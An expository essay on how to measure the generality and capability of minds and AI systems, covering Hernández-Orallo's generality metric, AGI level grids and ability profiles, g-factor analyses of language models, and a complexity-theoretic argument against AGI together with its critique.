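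The human brain is evidence that specialised parts can work together. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes people who can no longer recognise faces after damage to a particular brain region but can still recognise objects. In people born blind, however, the areas that normally handle vision can help with reading braille. Much of the brain is specialised, but some of that specialisation comes from experience, and the parts work together well enough for one person to raise money, judge a ship and choose a crew. The disadvantage of connecting them can't be as severe as in Armstrong's example, at least for the skills that people have.

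Another commenter thought that Armstrong's view didn't explain human success. People became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution could have produced a species specialised for either job. Armstrong replied that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot. He also doubted that evolution was an informative comparison.

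He had good reason to doubt it. People could take up chemical engineering within a few generations because they learn faster than evolution can build a specialist. That speed is a large advantage in a new domain, but a specialist, once built, might still outperform them. The rarity of general minds among animals also doesn't show that such minds take a lot of resources to build. Selection can produce only what it can reach through a series of useful or harmless steps, so a general design that needs few resources may never have evolved because its intermediate stages were no use to any animal.

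## Measuring generality and capability separately

Natural selection is obviously broader than MYCIN, but two people, or a person and a program, are harder to compare. Universal intelligence combines breadth and power in one score, and the g factor describes how members of a population differ. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues proposed separate measures of a single system's capability and generality. Capability is the area under the curve of the system's success against task difficulty. Generality is high when the system solves the easy problems and fails only on the hard ones.

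*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains why the variance of a system's scores doesn't work as a simpler measure of generality. A system that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has four times the variance of one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, although the only difference is that every score is doubled. On pass-or-fail problems, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share passed, so it gives no information beyond the average.

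Evenness also doesn't account for difficulty. In an example from the 2021 paper, two systems each solve 15 of 24 problems, which come in six groups. The first solves at least one problem in every group but fails every problem in one subject, however easy. The second solves nothing in two groups, both of them hard. Comparing only how evenly they succeed across the groups makes the first system look more general.

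### From a curve to two numbers

Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves, from 0 to 1. The metric needs four quantities:

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve;
- the same area with each success multiplied by its difficulty: M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh;
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²);
- generality: 1 ÷ S.

If a system solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond, its capability Ψ is c and M is c²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. No other curve with the same capability has a smaller M, because all the successes are at the easy end. Replacing an easy success with a hard one raises M and so lowers generality.

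Under this formula, capability can increase without any loss of generality. If a system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 improves until it solves everything up to difficulty 7, its capability rises by 3 and its spread stays at zero.

Because 1 ÷ S can be infinite and depends on the units of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues added a normalised version. For difficulties from 0 to q, it is

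γ = 1 − S² ÷ [Ψ(q − Ψ)].

It runs from +1, for a system that solves everything up to some level of difficulty, to −1, for one that solves only the hardest problems. A system that does equally well at every difficulty gets 0. The published formula contains a square root, which must be a mistake, because any system with a generality above 0 would require the square root of a negative number. The values below are calculated without the root.

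| Success on difficulties 0 to 10 | Capability | M | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 4, nothing beyond | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Half of everything up to 8, nothing beyond | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 40 per cent at every level | 4 | 20 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Nothing below 6, everything above | 4 | 32 | 6.9 | −1 |

For the system that solves half of everything up to 8, the area is 0.5 × 8 = 4, and M is 0.5 × 8²/2 = 16. The spread is √(32 − 16) = 4, so normalised generality is 1 − 16/24, or about 0.33. Another correction takes the square root of the number's absolute value and then restores its sign, which would give about 0.58. Both corrections rank systems in the same order, but they can produce different averages and correlations.

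The system in the last row shows why M is in the formula. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes an earlier version of the metric that measured only how much results varied among problems of the same difficulty. This system has no such variation, so it would have counted as perfectly general despite failing every easy problem.

### What people, animals and programs scored

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to old and new test results. Each correlation in the table is between normalised generality and capability.

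| Test | Who took it | Mean normalised generality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Object recognition | Humans, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, difficulty from similar flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, difficulty from a decision tree | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

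In the maze test, people had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. Each person tried 23 mazes, whose difficulty depended on features such as their size and the number of steps required. Among 496 people, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 13 per cent had negative generality, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. They may have relied on a trick that suited only some mazes, such as staying near the middle. Some individuals were very general, even though no single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variation in the results. This shows that a population can contain general individuals without having a strong g factor.

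In the letter series, people had to predict the next letter or fill in a missing one. For each program that can produce a given series, Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues added the program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time. They used the smallest total as the measure of the series' difficulty. With 48 people, the correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6.

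Twelve computer programs also attempted the letter series, and including them reduced the correlation to 0.32. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions and were very capable overall but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed that kind of pattern but failed easy ones that followed other patterns.

In the object recognition test, humans, macaques and networks chose which of two objects a distorted picture showed. The humans and macaques saw the picture for a tenth of a second. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest in the study but also among the least reliable. It comes from only eight data points, because the researchers pooled the answers of 1,472 people into one and those of five macaques into another. The range of difficulties was also narrow, so a high overall score almost guaranteed a curve with the shape that counts as general.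 Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues acknowledged that the setup might have caused the correlation.

The iris data contain measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The researchers measured how difficult a flower was to classify by counting how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to another species. On this scale, more capable programs tended to be less general. The most capable program, a neural network, had a capability of 0.80, while the most general, a kind of decision tree, had a capability of 0.53.

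The study reports 13 correlations between generality and capability in all, including results for chess programs, video-game players and orangutans. Ten are positive, but nine of the 13 are between −0.2 and 0.2, and some are different analyses of the same data. So the two are often positively correlated, but usually only weakly, and one can be high while the other is low.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

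The argument that generality matters less as ability rises goes back to Charles Spearman, the psychologist who discovered the g factor. He compared people of normal and low ability and found that the average correlation between tests was 0.47 in the normal group and 0.78 in the low-ability group. The g factor therefore explained less of the variation in test scores in the normal group, a pattern now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

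Spearman thought the hardest problems require a combination of particular skills that only the ablest people have. The psychologists Detterman and Daniel suggested in 1989 that a weakness in some central mental process impairs every ability that depends on it. People with such a weakness would do about equally badly on every test, while others could do well on some tests and badly on others.

Others think the tests produced the pattern. If both groups take the same test, the abler people find many questions easy and their scores bunch together at the top, which leaves less variation to correlate. In 1995 Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the less able group. The abler group then had the higher correlations, the reverse of the original pattern. The results of such experiments depend on what makes the harder problems hard. As Hernández-Orallo points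 out, a number series based on the Fibonacci numbers mostly tests whether someone has seen them before.

Hernández-Orallo also looked for the law among AI programs, using the entries in a 2015 video-game competition and a set of simple programs that acted in small artificial worlds. He didn't find it in either group, though he found no clear evidence for the opposite pattern.

The 2021 study tested instead whether more capable individuals are less general. Of the 13 correlations, only the −0.32 for irises suggests a noticeable decline in generality. But Spearman's claim was about correlations between tests across a population, which can be strong even if nobody in it is general. Suppose one person solves 30 per cent of the problems at every difficulty, another 50 per cent and another 70 per cent. The same people will do best on every test, so the tests will correlate strongly, yet each person's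 normalised generality is zero. The 2021 results are evidence against a general trade-off between capability and generality, but they don't settle whether Spearman was right about g.

### When limited resources favour generality

Hernández-Orallo (2018) argued in *I.G.* that, under certain conditions, a system's limited resources favour generality rather than specialisation.

Suppose an animal already solves every problem up to difficulty 10, and that learning to solve a problem takes effort equal to its difficulty. If it has 10.5 units of effort to spare, it could:

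1. learn to solve every problem between difficulties 10 and 11, which increases its capability by 1;
2. concentrate on a domain that contains a tenth of the problems at each difficulty, and reach difficulty 17.6 there, which increases its capability by a tenth of 7.6, or 0.76.

Improving across many domains adds more capability than specializing in one, because a specialist has to work on increasingly hard problems. With a fixed amount of effort, an animal can solve the most problems by learning the easy ones in every domain before the hard ones in any.

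This conclusion depends on every problem being equally likely and equally rewarding. If problems in the special domain came up 40 per cent more often than the others, concentrating on them would be worth about 1.06, compared with 1.04 for the general improvement. Hernández-Orallo accepts that an animal benefits from specialising in problems it can count on meeting, such as how to eat. Generality is more useful when the animal can't predict which problems it will face.

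The example also assumes that effort depends only on a problem's difficulty, not on what the animal already knows. A doctor who can diagnose common infections may need less effort to learn a rare one than to learn an equally difficult piece of law. That would favour specialisation. But learning to read helps with both medicine and law, which would favour generality. The example doesn't show which effect is larger in real minds.

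Storing a ready-made solution to every problem soon becomes impossible as difficulty rises. Suppose a problem's difficulty is the length of its shortest solution in bits, and the solutions have nothing in common. Storing them all takes about 18,000 bits up to difficulty 10, 40 million up to difficulty 20, and about 62 billion up to difficulty 30. A system that works out solutions as needed can save this space, but finding them takes time and data.

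Hernández-Orallo also ran a simulation with 200 individuals who got random results on 200 problems. Without selection, the correlation between generality and capability was −0.01. It rose to 0.62 when only individuals who achieved high capability with relatively little effort survived. This shows how pressure on resources could make generality and capability correlate in nature, but the result follows largely from the simulation's design, because selection favored success on problems that took little effort, and success on those problems is what makes a system general by this metric.

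### Consistency is different from breadth

The metric measures how reliably a system solves the easier problems in a particular test, not how many domains it can succeed in. The test may cover only one domain. If a chess program solved every chess problem up to some difficulty and none beyond, it would get a perfect score for generality on a test of chess problems.

Hernández-Orallo applied the metric to chess programs, using each opponent's final score in a tournament as its difficulty. The resulting capability and generality scores do not measure how many domains the programs could handle. At the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship in Reykjavik, the winner, Zappa, won every game except one, a draw with the program that finished last. Zappa had the highest capability of the 12 programs but only the tenth-highest generality, at 0.28. Jonny had the highest generality, at 1.11, with little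 more than half Zappa's capability.

A few lucky answers can also make a program look general. Several of the programs that attempted the letter series always gave the same letter. Nearly all of these had low generality, but the one that always answered "a" did not, because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy problems.

The metric does better when a test covers many domains. Suppose there are ten equally common domains with difficulties from 0 to 10. A specialist that solves everything in one domain and nothing elsewhere has a capability of 1 and a normalised generality of 0. A weak generalist that solves everything up to difficulty 1 has the same capability and a normalised generality of 1. Researchers don't have to divide the tasks into domains to detect a specialist, because its failures on easy problems lower its generality. This is an advantage because people often disagree about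 how to make that division.

However, a system that solves a random tenth of the problems in every domain has the same curve as the specialist, so it gets the same two scores. To tell them apart, we would have to draw a separate curve for each domain and count the domains in which the system meets some standard. That count is much closer to what most people mean by breadth, but it brings back the problem of dividing tasks into domains.

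### The choice of difficulty scale

Capability and generality both depend on how difficulty is measured. The classifiers' answers about the irises were the same in both analyses, but the correlation changed from −0.32 to 0.11 when researchers measured difficulty with a decision tree. The tree sorts flowers through a series of tests on their measurements, and a flower that needs more tests counts as harder. On this scale, a much simpler method called a linear discriminant replaced the neural network as the most capable program.

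Stretching or compressing the difficulty scale can change how systems compare in capability, even if the order of the problems stays the same. Suppose we replace each difficulty h with log₂(1 + h), which brings the hard problems closer together. The three systems all had a capability of 4 on the original scale, but now their scores differ. The system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has 2.32, the one that solves half of everything up to 8 has 1.58, and the one that solves 40 per cent at every level has 1.38. Their original scores were equal only under the assumption that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 9 to 10.

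*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes a more basic objection, that a valid measure of difficulty has to be specific to each agent. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend is the reverse. But if we ranked problems separately for each system by how hard it found them, every system would do best on the problems ranked easiest, and nearly all would look general. The metric therefore needs a common scale, though any such scale favours systems whose own order of difficulty matches it.

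Hernández-Orallo prefers to base difficulty on the resources a solution requires, as he did for the letter series. People who took that test mostly struggled with the series that the scale rated as hard, even though the scale was derived from computer programs. Such a scale still depends on the reference machine, but less severely than universal intelligence, whose weights are powers of two. If switching machines changes a program's length by up to 100 bits, a problem's difficulty changes by about 100 at most. That change is small for problems with difficulties in the millions, but it could completely reorder problems on a scale from 0 to 25.

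### Learning efficiency and average performance

The tests so far measured what people, animals and programs could already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula multiplies the skill a system reaches by how far the task differs from what the system was prepared for, then divides by the sum of the system's built-in knowledge and the experience it receives. It then averages the results over a chosen range of tasks.

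Suppose two programs start with 10 units of built-in knowledge each and reach the same level on the same task. If one learns from 90 units of experience and the other from 990, the first scores ten times as high. MYCIN would score close to zero despite its skill, because people supplied its medical rules and it learned nothing.

Chollet's definition is better than a test of existing skills for judging how a system will cope with something new. But it measures efficiency in terms of information and leaves out computing time and energy. Its final score is also an average, which hides how widely a system can learn. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest also applying their metric to how well systems acquire new skills. The difficulty of a task would then depend on how much training the learner receives and which skills it already has. Tasks could no longer be ranked on a single scale of difficulty,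 because some skills have to be learned before others. An animal, for example, has to recognise food before it can learn to find it.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose evaluating AI by generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. They found that a language model's results on Chollet's ARC puzzles were a poor guide to whether people preferred its answers or how well it did practical tasks. They also extend a theorem about learning several tasks at once, which implies that results from 100 tasks can predict performance on related tasks about ten times as precisely as results from one. This is a good reason to test on many tasks, but the average still doesn't measure breadth, because a model that scores 0.5 on every task has the same average as one that scores 1 on half of them and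 0 on the rest.

Their own example, in which engineers design robots to play handball, badminton and polo, shows the problem. An engineer who maximises average performance is supposed to produce a robot that can play all three, while one who concentrates on handball and badminton produces a robot that fails at polo. But if the versatile robot scores 0.6 at each sport and the specialised robot scores 1, 1 and 0, the specialised robot has the higher average, about 0.67, and is therefore more general by their definition.

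Later in the same paper, Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that an average can't distinguish a model that fails on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. They therefore bring back spread and, citing the 2021 study, call its reciprocal a direct measure of generality. However, unlike that study's formula, theirs measures how far a model's successes lie from their own average difficulty, so solving a wider range of problems increases the spread and lowers the generality score. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets a generality of 0.43, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 8 gets only 0.15.

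## Where AI systems stand on the two scales

Scoring capability and generality separately requires a shared set of tasks and an agreed scale of difficulty, and neither exists for AI as a whole. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind therefore used judgement to place systems on a grid of performance against generality. In 2023, all the strongest systems on the grid were narrow and the broad ones were weak. Language models have since become strong in many domains, though very unevenly.

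### The DeepMind grid

Each row of the grid is a level of performance relative to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with the writing of people fluent in English. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of mental tasks and can learn new ones.

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
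|---|---|---|
| Emerging: at least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent: at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on some tasks | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
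| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Stockfish is a chess engine.

The pattern resembles Feigenbaum's "law of nature", in which power falls as breadth rises, but the grid shows only what people had built by 2023. By then, engineers had spent decades on narrow programs and could choose tasks that suited computers, whereas ChatGPT was less than a year old.

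A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so language models appear in both the narrow and general columns. Suppose a model is at least Emerging on 90 tasks out of 100, Competent on 40 and Expert on 10. It is broad at the Emerging level and narrow at the Expert level, and no single cell can show both. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a general system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, because people cannot do every task either.

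Below these levels is level 0, "No AI", which includes calculator software. This level is based on how software works rather than how well it performs. By performance alone, a calculator would be superhuman under the top row's definition, because it beats every human at arithmetic.

### Degrees of breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, called the grid a valuable starting point, but argued that generality comes in degrees and not just two kinds. They proposed five levels above zero:

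1. A single task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. They put AlphaGo here.
2. A set of related tasks with a common structure, such as those involved in driving a Waymo car.
3. Several domains that require different abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level.
4. Most domains of human thought.
5. All of them.

A self-driving car has to plan routes, obey signs and avoid cyclists, so it makes sense to rank it as more general than a program that only plays Go. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can reasonably tie on generality, because Claude's ability to use tools and carry out longer tasks is mostly a difference in power.

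However, the standard of success seems to change between levels. AlphaGo qualified for level 1 by mastering Go, while ChatGPT-3.5 qualified for level 3 because it could complete tasks in several domains, even though it had mastered few of those domains. If every level required AlphaGo's degree of mastery, ChatGPT-3.5 might not qualify for any.

### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single level with a profile of ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are organised. A system that scored a total of 100 would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

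| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, so they reflect added breadth. Another ten came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-4 already had some ability and GPT-5 was stronger. Most of the rest came from reasoning.

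Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns in one session for use in later ones. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objected that under equal weighting a system can earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system with a total score of 90 and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommended reporting the whole profile of scores.

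As with Armstrong's toy minds, the result depends on how we combine the scores. The sum more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the lowest score stayed at zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the stricter reading, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult in every ability, and concludes that the models of 2025 don't.

Models can sometimes work around a missing ability. A model that can't store memories may instead reread everything relevant each time, if it all fits in its context window (the text the model can process at once). Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They consider this rereading inefficient and think it fails on tasks that build on days or weeks of earlier work.

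Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. But if generality means being able to succeed in many domains, a successful workaround, such as rereading a long file to recover one fact, has to count toward it. The workaround still counts against the system's power, because rereading the file takes far more computation than remembering the fact.

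Burnell and colleagues list ten abilities of their own and propose scoring a system on each by the percentage of people it outperforms, in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would measure speed separately, across all ten abilities, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. This suits the idea of power better than a single speed score would, since power depends on time in every domain.

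Their scale has a ceiling, though. A system slightly better than the best person and one a thousand times better would both outperform 100 per cent of the sample. So far they have drawn profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they say existing tests of attention, learning, social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking have large gaps.

### From weak generalists to strong ones

Language models were general before they were powerful. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could attempt translation, legal questions and poetry. But it scored only about 44 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25 per cent. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a curve to the best MMLU scores up to 2025, and the curve levels off at 94 per cent. Across the models he studied, scores on a set of competition mathematics problems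 rose by about 34 percentage points a year.

Krakauer found that the best scores on every major benchmark rose between 2020 and 2025, including those on tests of programming and graduate-level science. The models had therefore become stronger in several fields. But once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, its score doesn't measure how much harder a problem it could solve.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that scores like these don't separate a model's ability from what it saw in training. A model may fail a test because it can't reason well or because its training data didn't cover the subject, and it may succeed because it has seen the answers. They reject an argument by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. That argument relies on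 a series of increasingly demanding levels of performance, which they say proves nothing unless each test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

Their objection is strong against success on any single published test, but weaker against success on many unrelated tests with newly written questions. A developer can prepare a model for a particular set of puzzles much more easily than for every subject an examiner might choose.

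### General models against specialists

High scores don't show whether a general model can match a specialist built for the same task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Centaur, a model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments. Centaur's developers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, and trained it further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 experiments.

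Da Pelo and colleagues used the two-step task, in which people make two choices in a row to win a reward, and the first choice usually, but not always, leads to the expected second stage. They gave language models other than Centaur a description of the task's structure but no special training on it. These models could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

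So a description of a task can sometimes replace specialised training. However, this was only one task, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Centaur is also an unusual specialist, because it is a general model with a small trained addition and covers many kinds of experiment. Stockfish, which was designed for a single game, would be much harder for a general model to beat.

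A general model that matched a specialist might still need far more computation. A model like Llama 3.1 70B performs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) every time it produces a word or part of a word. That is about 140 billion operations, around twelve times as many as IBM says Deep Blue could perform in one second, not counting its special chess chips.

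A general system can also use the specialist instead of competing with it. If a language model can run Stockfish and copy its moves, the combined system plays chess as well as Stockfish, though it needs enough compute to run both. It would score as superhuman at chess in a test of the whole system, but not in a test of the language model alone. DENDRAL combined general methods with specialised rules in much the same way.

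### Whether abilities still rise together

Krakauer looked for a g factor in AI by treating 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as if they were people taking 14 mental tests. Many results were missing, so each calculation used only some of the models and tests. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one main component explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent he cites for human tests.

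This is partly because later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent. He reports that Ilić and Gignac found about 66 per cent in an earlier study of 591 models.

He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks:

| Release date | Models | Share explained by the main component |
|---|---|---|
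| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last group includes models designed to reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 64 per cent as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, although they still have a strong general factor.

The evidence for this fall is thin, because the last figure comes from only four models. Even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common, chance would typically produce a main component that explained around 60 per cent of the variation in a group this small. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor statistically. When he added the models one by one in order of release, without dividing them into groups, the main component always explained more than 90 per cent. The strongest models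 also get nearly everything right on some older benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. Psychologists raised the same problem with Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

Krakauer also subtracted the main component from the scores on five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce a similar average. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the main component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

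Models that did unusually well on competition mathematics for their overall level also tended to do well on graduate-level science questions, with a correlation of 0.59. The same was true of simple word problems and programming, with a correlation of 0.53. Some models therefore seem relatively better at difficult reasoning, and others at carrying out routine steps. This needn't make either kind narrow, since a model could improve at both but faster at one.

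### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking people and AI systems on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Like Majumdar, they see no neutral way to weight all possible tasks, so they consider any single score arbitrary. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI can combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make.

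Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image recognition as one example. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Some critics took this as proof that such programs only appear to recognise objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see. People also make absurd mistakes when looking at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A system that works differently from a brain will make different mistakes, so an error that no human would make isn't enough to judge what else the system can do.

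This is convincing for isolated errors, but frequent errors across many domains would be evidence against generality. Even rare errors can severely limit what a system accomplishes. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time.

The argument also affects Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality, which may underrate a strange system if we rank problems by how hard people find them.

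Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to success. We may be able to infer something about a person's other abilities from a high IQ score, because human abilities tend to go together. A program can do well on the same test without having those other abilities. GPT-5's abilities vary widely, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

Krakauer's results suggest a limit to this objection. Among language models, a high score on one benchmark does predict high scores on others, so it is reasonable evidence of how a model will do on similar tests. But his benchmarks were mostly written questions with easily checked answers, so they give little reason to expect the same pattern for memory, vision or running a business.

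Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to abandon the division into narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, but they accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. We can also compare some systems without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another in every domain and better in some, it ranks higher whatever positive weights we give the domains. A person and a language model are harder to rank because each is better at some things, so a useful comparison has to name the domains.

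Some researchers expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and AI systems are built differently. That difference makes different mistakes likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people will always be better at something. A calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people can't beat it at any kind of long division.

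## The dispute over finite resources, 2024 to 2026

No finite machine can be the best at every task, just as no person can beat a calculator at long division. Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers made the stronger claim that limits on time, energy and data rule out general intelligence. One group offered a mathematical proof about learning from examples. Yann LeCun used chess to argue that human generality is an illusion, and he and three co-authors then urged AI researchers to give up generality as a goal.

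### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2023) give the proof in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2024. They claim that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no real computer could finish. They conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a decoy. Intractability falls short of strict impossibility because an intractable problem is still solvable in principle, as Thaller (2024) noted in *AI and ML*, a message to a mailing list on computing in the humanities.

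The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples of human behaviour from a source D, each of which pairs a situation with what somebody did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance would. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n),

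where s is a situation from D, B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that suit s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method can also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

This is a very low standard. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours suit a situation, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time. With a margin of 1/n², where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, a program facing 1,000-bit situations would have to succeed only 5.0001 per cent of the time.

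The Ingenia Theorem, as van Rooij and colleagues call their result, is that even this task is intractable. They derive it from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara's work of 2022 had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, a source produces pairs made of a string of bits, x, and a single bit, y. Either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The proof goes roughly like this:

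1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked for every source of examples.
2. Give it pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Try the resulting program on new pairs.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail to beat a coin toss, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nobody can do that, no such method exists.

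The last step relies on standard but unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. Most computer scientists accept this, so relying on it isn't a serious weakness.

### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

The serious weakness is in the first step. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this step assumes a method that works for every source a computer could sample quickly. Dr Ingenia needs a method for only one source, human behaviour. Her method might fail completely on pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the remaining steps don't follow.

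Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people writing to each other mostly use real words and recognisable grammar. A learner can rule out countless sources of data in advance because no human could have produced them.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label the photographs is also intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. The proof would likewise imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, though this is easy to learn.

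His other comparison is with SAT, a famous hard problem. Imagine a party with 50 possible guests and a list of conditions, such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob and Carl can't both come". There are 2⁵⁰ possible guest lists, about a million billion, and no known method quickly finds a suitable one for every set of conditions. But if each condition mentions at most two people, a fast method works by following the consequences of each choice. For example, if Ann stays away, Bob must come, so Carl can't. This version is easy even though the general problem is hard, so a proof about the general problem doesn't settle how hard a particular version is.

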